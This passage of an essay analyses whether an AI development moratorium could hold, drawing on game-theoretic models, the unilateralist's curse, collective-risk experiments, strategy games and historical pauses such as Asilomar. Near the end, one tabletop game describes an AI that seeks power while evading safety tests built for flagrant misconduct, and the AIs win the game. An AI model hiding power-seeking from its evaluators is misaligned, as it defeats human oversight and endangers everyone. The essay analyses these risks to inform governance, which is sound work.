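| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 1 | 80% | 82% | 82% |
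| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% | 65% |

Adding teams nearly always raises the risk. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and to build trust.

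Their finding about information complicates the design of inspections. Inspectors who count a rival's chips also reveal how close the race is, and if a moratorium then collapses, the leader will know how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. Ignorance might make engineers more careful, but it might also make governments more reckless. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments may both overestimate their own strength and both be willing to fight.

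We can't use the model to tell whether prevention works, because it has no option to decline to build AI. Even teams that choose complete safety stay in the race, and one team always finishes.

### When a pause is the selfish choice

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not yet gone through peer review, ask whether a state that cares only about itself would ever pause. They consider two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which either races or pauses. Four quantities determine what the states do:

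- Δ, the capability gap, is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and wealth. At 0 the states are level.
- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1, so C = 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as winning is good.
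- σ is the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and how. When it is small, a slight lead almost guarantees victory.

A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, while one that races has a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15 percent chance that it loses control if it wins. Racing also makes the state faster, which multiplies its odds of winning against a paused rival by exp(B), where B = (1 − 0.85)/σ.

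Take two equally matched states with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 3. Then B is 1.5, and a state that races alone raises its odds from 1:1 to about 4.5:1, an 82 percent chance of winning. A victory won by racing is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40. If the rival wins safely, the state gets 0. If a racing rival wins, the state gets −0.15 × 3 = −0.45, because it shares in any disaster. Weighting these by the chance of each gives the state's expected payoffs:

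| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| State races | 0.33 | −0.03 |

A state does better to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races, so both pausing and both racing are equilibria. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust.

Their appendix gives the thresholds for any values. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state answers a pause with a pause if

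C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − exp(−B)) × q − 1,

and it pauses even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) × (exp(B) − 1) × q − 1.

Here s is the safety level of a racing state. For the two equal states, the thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. If both estimate the harm from losing control at less than 1.59, they race, in the world called Preemption. Between 1.59 and 8.86, they are in the world called Trust. Above 8.86, each would pause whatever the other did, which Roussel and colleagues call Safe Harmony.

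The remaining world, Subversion, requires one state to be ahead. With Δ at 0.2, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning on equal terms. Once C passes 1.35, it pauses regardless of what the laggard does. The laggard keeps racing until C passes 3.56, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. At C = 3, two equal states could sustain a pause, but if a leader paused, the laggard would race to overtake it. This is a problem for the plan to wait until one power is ahead and then stop. With a much larger lead, the laggard would have almost no chance of winning, but in the model it would still race.

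Sharing the benefits of AI makes a pause easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for a mutual pause between equals drops from 1.59 to 0.81. Doubling the uncertainty σ lowers it similarly, to 0.76. That suggests a pause will become harder to agree on as superintelligence gets closer and governments grow more confident that they know how to build it. People who would save the world's one pause for the last moment, hoping to do better research then, have to weigh that benefit against the greater difficulty of reaching an agreement.

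Allowing C to exceed 1, which Roussel and colleagues present as an advance on the older model, makes less difference than it seems to. Adding C to every payoff and dividing by 1 + C leaves all the choices unchanged and turns the payoffs into those of the older model, with enmity equal to W/(1 + C). For example, a cost of 3 with a winner-takes-all prize is equivalent to an enmity of 0.25. Greater fear of losing control therefore has the same effect as lower enmity between rivals. The outcome changes because states must choose between racing and pausing, and can't reduce their precautions gradually.

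"Pausing" in this model means waiting until AI is safe, and the model assumes that waiting works. When both states pause, one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence. The model has no outcome in which superintelligence is never built, so it is not evidence that states would choose lasting restraint.

### The fifteen percent

Much depends on the 15 percent figure, which has little support. Roussel and colleagues report that median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 percent, that between 38 and 51 percent of some 2,700 surveyed researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to very severe disasters, and that an earlier survey found an estimated 31 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Fifteen percent is within that range, but the surveys provide no particular reason to choose it. The share of researchers who say "at least 10 percent" is not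 an average of their estimates. The model also requires an estimate of the extra risk that comes from hurrying, and these figures don't compare a hurried project with a careful one.

Recalculating the thresholds for two equal states, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, shows how much the choice matters:

| Risk when racing | Cost at which a state joins a mutual pause | Cost at which it pauses alone |
|---|---|---|
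| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

A higher risk makes a mutual pause easier but a lone pause much harder, because s determines both the risk and the speed of the race in the model. A riskier race is also faster, so a state that pauses alone falls further behind. If the risk falls from 15 to 5 percent but the speed advantage stays the same, a state joins a mutual pause only when C reaches 6.8. A government that trusts its own engineers to keep the risk low is therefore much harder to bring into a moratorium, even if it agrees that losing control would be terrible.

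Rendall and colleagues want governments to share methods for keeping AI under control, because no state gains when a rival loses control. They mention that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing such methods would make a race less deadly, but it would also weaken each state's selfish reason to pause. That may well be a good tradeoff, but advocates of a moratorium should take it into account.

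Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see losing control as a worse outcome, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes. Much of that evidence shows how worried people are or how likely they think disaster is, not how bad they think it would be compared with losing to China. Roussel and colleagues concede that the conditions for a pause currently look limited.

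### A dilemma of trust

People who think a race is inevitable often have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game, each player does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that superintelligence instead presents a trust dilemma like the situation Carlsmith imagined, in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

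The argument rests on two assumptions shared by those who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. If the first is true, rivals have a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system that could defeat every army could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government. These dangers would be great enough that each state would prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

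One of their examples shows why this provides little comfort without trust. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build. But if inspections reduced the 20 percent to 5, it would abstain by the same reasoning.

How much trust is enough? Let R be a state's payoff when both sides hold back, T its payoff when it races alone, P its payoff when both race, and S its payoff when it holds back alone. In a trust dilemma it should hold back if it thinks the other will do so with a probability of at least

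(P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

With C = 3, each of the two equal states needs about 48 percent confidence that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman use more lopsided payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race. If racing alone is worth 2 and holding back alone is worth 0, a state needs only 11 percent confidence. This supports their claim that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

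However, the reason they give is not quite right. The required confidence depends on how much a state would lose by holding back alone, compared with how much it would lose by racing against a partner who held back. They say it falls as the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens, but that gap doesn't appear in the formula. A government that is very afraid of being left behind therefore needs a lot of reassurance, however bad it thinks a race would be.

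Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about inspection. They cite the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control works best when inspectors can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of society. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. This is plausible for a secret government programme, but less so for today's frontier developers, who train their most capable models to sell them and may not know in advance which one will be superintelligent. Katzke and Futerman admit that spreading a training run across many sites, or finding much more efficient methods, would make control harder.

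Rendall and colleagues agree that a race would be a mistake for both superpowers, because at most one side can win, the contest could lead to war, and humanity might lose control of the result. But they question whether a race is under way. They write that China does not obviously talk or behave as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, and that Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls didn't look like a determined effort to do so either. Washington has since tightened the controls again. If there is no race yet, American talk of one could help to start it.

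But they are less hopeful than Katzke and Futerman about a permanent limit, because they expect better algorithms to eventually put superintelligence within reach of widely available hardware. Two governments in a trust dilemma can both want to stop, but that would not prevent a third party from building superintelligence without their data centres.

### Cheating over time

The parties to a moratorium would in effect renew it every month, and each could respond to what the others had done. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this as a continuous-time game in which two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from zero (a pause) to one (a full race). In this game, if firms count some of the harm to society as their own loss, they hold back more easily, and there are fewer conditions under which both always race.

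A simpler model from the standard theory of repeated games shows the effect of detection. In each period, two sides choose whether to hold back or race. R, T and P mean the same as before, but are now payoffs per period. δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a side gives to the next period relative to this one. It is low if the side is impatient or doubts that the game will continue. The lag d is the number of periods a cheater can race before the other side notices and responds. After that, both race permanently.

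A side that holds back gets R in every period. A cheater gets T for d periods and then P. Averaged over time with the weights δ, that is T(1 − δ^d) + Pδ^d, so cheating doesn't pay if

δ^d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose T = 4, R = 3 and P = 1, so that the right-hand side is one third. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), every round from the fifth onwards had a 20 percent chance of being the last, which corresponds to δ = 0.8. At that value, restraint holds with a detection lag of four periods (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41) but not five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328). At δ = 0.95, it holds with a lag of up to 21 periods, so governments that give more weight to the future can tolerate slower inspections.

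These numbers are for a prisoner's dilemma, where T is larger than R. In a trust dilemma, T is smaller than R, so the right-hand side is negative and the condition holds for any lag. Inspectors would then serve to reassure honest parties, who gain nothing by cheating.

The condition fails if one defection wins permanently. It depends entirely on the threat that a cheater will fall back to P, but a state that has used those d periods to build a superintelligence it controls, and with it an unbeatable military, has no reason to accept P and can't be forced to. Patience then makes defection more attractive, because a patient government values a permanent victory more highly than an impatient one does.

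Even a small chance of such a victory can make cheating worthwhile. Consider the same payoffs, with δ = 0.95 and a detection lag of four periods. If a successful cheater would receive a payoff of 20 in every later period, cheating is worthwhile when its chance of succeeding before anyone notices is above roughly 9 percent. Without that permanent prize, a four-period lag would be more than short enough to deter cheating.

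So inspectors have to find a secret project before it succeeds, and the other parties have to be able to stop it by pressure, sabotage or force. How much time they have depends on who cheats. Carlsmith's rogue developer, starting well behind, would need years just to reach the point where the leaders stopped, while a leader that cheated would already be there.

### More than two players

Roussel and colleagues admit that the world is multipolar, but they model only two players because computing power and talent are so highly concentrated. This simplification is reasonable as a model of governments today, since most other countries could not train a frontier model without chips or data centres that the United States or China can influence.

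The model describes the decision-makers less well, because neither government has yet shown that it can make all of its competing companies stop. Roussel and colleagues say they left out the contests inside each country and the election cycles that push leaders towards short-term choices. They also note that more states might become capable of building superintelligence, and expect that a pause would then be rational under a narrower range of conditions.

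A rough extension of their model suggests how much the required confidence rises with the number of actors. With two equal states, each needed about 48 percent confidence that the other would pause. Suppose instead that a state faces several rivals who decide independently, and that a single one of them racing would hurt it as much as the lone rival's racing did. It still needs about 48 percent confidence that all of them will pause. That means it must be 69 percent sure of each rival when there are three actors in total, 92 percent sure when there are ten, and 96 percent sure when there are twenty. Inspections that are good enough for a treaty between two superpowers may be far too weak for one among twenty developers.

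### The unilateralist's curse

The players in the models so far have been selfish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that having more agents can make a harmful action more likely even when they all want only what is best for everyone. Suppose each of N agents could release some invention. Nobody knows its true value, so each agent estimates it, with some random error, and releases the invention if the estimate is positive. If the invention is actually harmful and each agent has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The most optimistic agent decides for everybody, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

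The chance that at least one agent wrongly acts rises quickly with the number of agents. If the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the action's true value is −1, a single agent wrongly acts 16 percent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent, and with twenty it is 97 percent. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead and the planet cools. They also give a real example from 1859, when a landowner named Thomas Austin did what many others could have done but had not, and released a dozen or two rabbits from England in Australia, thinking they could do little harm.

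The unilateralist's curse matters most for a moratorium meant to last until AI is safe. If each developer decides for itself when that condition is met, the most easily satisfied one will restart first, and it may do so in good faith. Requiring unanimous agreement to resume work would let the most pessimistic party keep a beneficial technology on hold, and requiring it to begin the halt could mean that no halt ever happens. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the UN Security Council.

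They call their remedy the principle of conformity. Agents should be slower to act alone than their own judgement suggests. They can pool their information or require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. In one example, each of four agents should act only if its estimate is above 1 instead of above 0. They can also leave the decision to the group, such as by majority vote. Even letting the tallest person decide works fairly well, since it replaces the most optimistic judgement with an arbitrary one. These methods might restrain several developers who care about the common good, but they don't restrain a developer who doesn't care about it.

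Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own argument. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, relies on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that people in the past may have been far too deferential, in which case a bias towards acting alone helped to offset this, and that scientists today are much less deferential.

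Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions often take care of the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because years of trials will catch the harm. The curse is serious where no such filter exists, which happens when there is a small chance of enormous harm, when regulation is weak, or when the technology is new. Armstrong thinks future AI meets all three conditions. History's celebrated mavericks mostly worked where the world could survive their mistakes, so their record is a poor guide to superintelligence.

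### The odds over ten years

The earlier calculation of the odds that developers keep to a halt for one year also works for ten years. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each of N actors independently has probability p of breaching a worldwide moratorium in any year, and that a single breach ends it. The moratorium then survives ten years with probability (1 − p)^(10N).

| Actors | Yearly chance of a breach by each | Chance of surviving ten years |
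|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 55% |
| 20 | 2% | 2% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 67% |

The result depends almost entirely on the product of p and N. Going from three actors to twenty makes the moratorium almost certain to fail, but making each actor ten times as reliable more than offsets this. Advocates of prevention can therefore try to lower either number. Control over chips keeps N small, while inspections, penalties and a change in technological culture would have to reduce p. Better algorithms would raise N again. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects in 37 countries aiming to build general AI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the projects had no realistic chance of success with the hardware they could get.

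Independence is the most doubtful assumption. A newly published shortcut or a war scare might tempt many actors in the same year. If breaches cluster like this, more years pass without a breach than the formula implies. In the extreme case, where all twenty actors would breach in the same years, the moratorium's probability of surviving the decade is 0.98¹⁰, or 82 percent, instead of 2 percent. Suspicion, however, can make survival less likely, because a rumour that one party is cheating can raise every other party's p even if nobody has breached. In a trust dilemma, that may be enough to end the agreement.

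Actors also differ in how likely they are to breach. If nineteen of twenty would never breach and the last had a 20 percent chance of doing so each year, the moratorium would have an 11 percent chance of lasting ten years, and making the other nineteen more reliable would not raise that chance.

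## Laboratory experiments and strategy games

Players in a game-theoretic model know the payoffs and never act out of spite, loyalty or confusion. Because real people do act for these reasons, researchers have put volunteers in similar situations and paid them according to the results. Most of these experiments are about climate change, which economists worried about long before they worried about superintelligence. The experiments test whether the members of a group will each give something up to avoid a disaster that would hurt them all. A moratorium would require the same of governments and firms.

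### Paying to avoid a shared loss

Milinski and colleagues ran an influential early version in 2008. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, each group had six players with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, each player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing that money, depending on the group.

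A fair share was €20. At a 90 percent risk, players would keep an average of only €4 each if they all paid nothing, but €20 each if they all paid their share. At 50 percent the two choices were worth the same, and at 10 percent paying nothing was worth €36. So only the groups facing a 90 percent risk had a strong reason to reach the target, and only about half of them did. People paid more when the risk was higher, but most groups narrowly missed the target, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, so they paid nearly the full amount and still faced the loss.

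Groups do better if their members can talk. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a similar game in which players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. The messages had no effect on determined free riders, but they helped cooperative players keep contributing after the group had fallen behind. This gives climate negotiators a reason to work with existing goodwill instead of trying to convert sceptics. The finding is less reassuring for AI, because one unconverted developer could do far more damage than a free rider who keeps €20 in the game.

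### When the players know where the danger lies

For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into groups of ten. The students were not told that the game was about climate change. Each had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, every member lost €15. Each student also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so nobody could leave in debt.

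Before buying chips, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, though neither was binding. Barrett and Dannenberg varied what the students knew about the threshold and the loss. When either was uncertain, a spinning wheel determined its value after the students had bought their chips.

| What the students knew | Threshold | Loss per student | Average chips bought | Groups that averted the loss |
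|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups averted the loss. In each of the two groups that failed, a single student bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, only four of 20 groups bought enough chips to have any chance of averting the loss. The best chance among those four was 20 percent, and all four failed.

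The groups that failed had promised more. When the students knew the loss but not the threshold, they proposed 166 chips on average, compared with 152 when they knew both. They also pledged slightly more, but 82 percent of these students then bought less than they had pledged. In a questionnaire, students said they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg compare this to the climate talks, where governments agreed on an ambitious temperature goal and then pledged too little to reach it.

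The payoffs explain the collapse. Suppose the threshold is exactly 150 and the other nine students have bought 15 chips each. The tenth student can save €6 by buying nothing but would lose €15.75, so keeping the promise is in that student's own interest. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk, plus the usual €0.05, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten students together, so uncertainty about the threshold turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would all gain if everybody kept buying but no student gains by buying alone.

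By the same arithmetic, cooperation should return if the range of possible thresholds is narrow enough. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) puts the limit on its width at X/(c − b), where X is the loss, c the price of an expensive chip and b what that chip pays back to its buyer. With the experiment's values, that is 15/0.95, or 15.8 chips. The experiment compared five ranges, all centred on 150, with ten groups of ten students for each.

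| Possible thresholds | Worth of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that averted the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.05, if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain, the other 6 with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

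The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups. The rows in between are new and fit the theory well. Reducing the range from 100 chips to 20 made the students much more honest but didn't save any groups. Reducing it further, from 20 to 10, did save groups.

### A danger whose threshold nobody knows

Nobody knows how much training compute a superintelligence would need, or which capability would put an AI system beyond human control. The students in Magdeburg knew the range of possible thresholds and that every value in it was equally likely. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* describes an experiment in which some groups knew neither the threshold nor the probabilities of its possible values, which is the closest of these cases to AI. Every group that knew the threshold succeeded, and uncertainty did the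 most harm when the probabilities were also unknown.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that groups cooperate more when they know a dangerous threshold exists, even if they don't know where it is, than when there is no threshold. Warnings about superintelligence might therefore persuade governments to do something, but not enough to avoid the danger.

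Developers and government institutes already test models for dangerous capabilities, and better tests would narrow the range of uncertainty about the danger. But the Magdeburg results suggest that even a large improvement could not be enough to sustain an agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg raise a similar concern about early warning signals for the climate, which may give false alarms, fail completely, or arrive when there is little time left to act.

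The formula for the dividing line is more encouraging, because it depends on the size of the loss. Had the students stood to lose €95 instead of €15, cooperation would have been in their own interest even with the range from 100 to 200. A government that expected superintelligence to kill everyone would have far more to lose than that. Nobody has tested the prediction with stakes anywhere near so high, and such an experiment would be unethical.

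Not every government would see it that way, and the experiments provide little evidence about this. When Barrett and Dannenberg made the loss uncertain, it was always at least €10, enough to make keeping a promise worthwhile. The result shows that people cooperate when they disagree about whether a disaster will be bad or very bad. It doesn't show what happens when some of them expect no disaster, which is Carlsmith's problem of the actor who believes the risk is imaginary.

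Another difference is that the students' chips add up, so a generous student can make up for a mean one, while one developer's caution can't cancel out another's recklessness. This makes the AI problem harder than the students' game, at least with many developers. But a frontier developer that stops removes one of the few projects that could cause the disaster, whereas an extra chip barely changed a student's own risk.

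A treaty could set a limit that everyone knows, such as 10^26 FLOP, even if no one knows where the real danger begins. But a developer that trained a slightly larger model would probably suffer no disaster, so fear alone wouldn't keep developers within the limit. The other parties would have to punish violations. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this approach for the climate, and point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries outside it. A country that would lose more from such restrictions than it gains by staying out will want to join, provided it expects others to join too. The equivalent for AI might be to refuse chips to countries that stay outside a moratorium.

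### Choosing between speed and safety

Experiments in which people play an AI race are much rarer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han paired up 338 online participants, each of whom acted as a company developing a technology. In every round, the two players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The company further ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied companies split the prize.

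A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. People's general taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

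The level of risk may have mattered so little because it barely changed the payoff from choosing Unsafe once against a rival who always chose Safe. In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize. Allowing for the chance of a setback, that was worth about 103 units when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 99 when it was 90 percent.

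Players tended to respond to their rival's last choice. If two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This can also support restraint, since players were more likely to switch to Safe after a rival had chosen it. People would behave roughly this way in a trust dilemma, although in any single round of this game Unsafe had the higher payoff whatever the rival did.

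The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker than the evidence for copying. Among players who had both just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step of lead, but this result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out first-round choices. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate instead linked being ahead with slightly more risk-taking. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

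Even a firmer result would have limited bearing on prevention. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so there was no shared disaster to avoid. Players could slow down but not stop. Of the players, 44 percent came from South Africa and 11 percent from Poland, and there is no sign that any had run a technology company. Han had funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI development. The failed predictions are at least some evidence that the funding did not shape what the researchers reported.

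### Officials and experts around a table

Strategy games have more realistic players and choices, but they are harder to count and compare. The longest-running one about AI is Intelligence Rising, which academics have been developing since 2019. Participants use cards and dice to play government leaders and company executives as AI becomes more powerful. In 2024 the developers reviewed 43 games, using facilitators' observations. They concluded that technology companies generally end up racing, and that they talk about safety to governments but often neglect it internally, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

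TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a strategy game played in Paris by 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China in a simulated 2026. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players' decision to block exports is some evidence of how such people think, but the link to an invasion came from the game, and its accuracy depends on how well the designers understood the Chinese government.

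The artificial setting could bias the results in either direction. Someone playing a chief executive has no shareholders to answer to, which should make it easier to slow down, but also faces no real war or catastrophe, which makes it easier to race. People may also take more risks because an eventful game is more fun.

RAND, an American research institute, runs exercises with a narrower purpose. Participants act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and recommend how the United States should respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises that used a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants wanted a more aggressive response if they believed that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most mental work) would gain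 an advantage. This fits the models, in which a larger prize for the winner makes a pause harder to sustain.

Another *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Four runs are too few to estimate how often officials would choose a given response. Because the participants form an American committee, such exercises can show how advisers might reason about a rival, but not whether the United States and that rival would slow down together.

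The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes both sides in its games. It ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, its scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. More recently it has tried games in which one government is unusually worried and competent. A participant in two of these games said they ended very differently.

In a game based on a scenario called Plan A, the American government was the worried one. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. China had little reason to refuse, because without a deal the United States would probably win the race, and China would face both American dominance and the risk that the AI escaped control. Almost any agreement that gave China a share of the benefits was better than that.

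In the other game, which the AIs won easily, China was the worried government, and it considered both American dominance and human extinction unacceptable. It could not get a pause because the United States had more computing power and more influence abroad, and even partners such as Brazil would not back the Chinese proposal for fear of opposing Washington. The American companies did not detect that their AI was seeking power, because their safety tests covered mainly flagrant misconduct that this AI would have avoided anyway.

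These two games add a bargaining option that Roussel and colleagues' model leaves out. In the model, a laggard may keep racing to overtake a leader that pauses. In the Plan A game, the American players could offer a pause while threatening to resume the race if China refused. This option is a reason to negotiate while one country still has a lead, and it gives that country's government the most influence over the result.

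But the organizers had decided beforehand that the American government would be more alarmed and competent than they expect it to be. The game therefore shows what might follow if a leading government wants a pause, but not how likely that is. Each ending also comes from a single game. One organizer thinks China could have played more boldly by pressing for a deal early, but agrees that its position was difficult. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act.

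In the game where China was the worried government, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan even more important, because each month's new chips now added proportionally more to the computing power that remained. An attack meant to hold back AI could therefore give governments a new reason to fight over chip factories.

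## Technologies that were held back, and for how long

Scientists, companies and governments have held back technologies for anywhere from months to decades. The cases that matter most for AI are those in which many people could have gone ahead, because no single owner can halt AI development when many states and firms compete.

### Two pauses that ended

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that someone might create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from tumour viruses. Many laboratories could have done the experiments anyway, because the methods were cheap and already published, but no violation became known. Nobody inspected the laboratories, but a biologist who ignored the letter would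 have had to publish the work to get any credit, which would have revealed the violation.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. These included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned the precautions into rules for its grants in 1976 and began relaxing them about three years later, when the feared accidents had not happened. By 1982 drug companies were selling insulin from engineered bacteria.

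Berg and his colleagues wanted the pause only to give them time to design precautions, and it did. It would have failed as a way to stop genetic engineering. They had advantages that AI developers lack. They gave up a few months of research, hardly any companies depended on the work yet, and the people at Asilomar knew enough about bacteria to agree on what careful research would look like.

The American government held back a narrower kind of research for longer. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at its own laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. This "gain-of-function" pause affected about 20 projects, though the NIH soon let roughly half of them continue. The pause ended in December 2017, and officials then reviewed risky proposals one at a time. A funder can see what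 it pays for, so cheating was hardly an issue, but laboratories with other sources of money could carry on. People still disagreed about the research after three years of debate, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension.

### One breach in secret and one in public

President Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969. His advisers considered such weapons unreliable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile them. The Soviet Union joined, and at about the same time set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug company. It hid much of a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

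The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the true scale of the Soviet weapons programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. A trust dilemma fails in this way when neither side can check whether the other is complying.

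Most other members seem to have kept the convention, though, probably partly because few generals wanted the weapons. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives the Soviet programme as its best example of a government doing something widely considered unethical because it thinks it can get away with it. Moral revulsion gave the Soviet government a reason to hide the programme but wasn't enough to make it stop.

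Revulsion worked better against heritable genome editing, which changes the genes of an embryo and of any descendants. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit called it irresponsible to attempt this before scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited twin girls as embryos, disabling a gene to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had heard about his plans, but none had warned the public.

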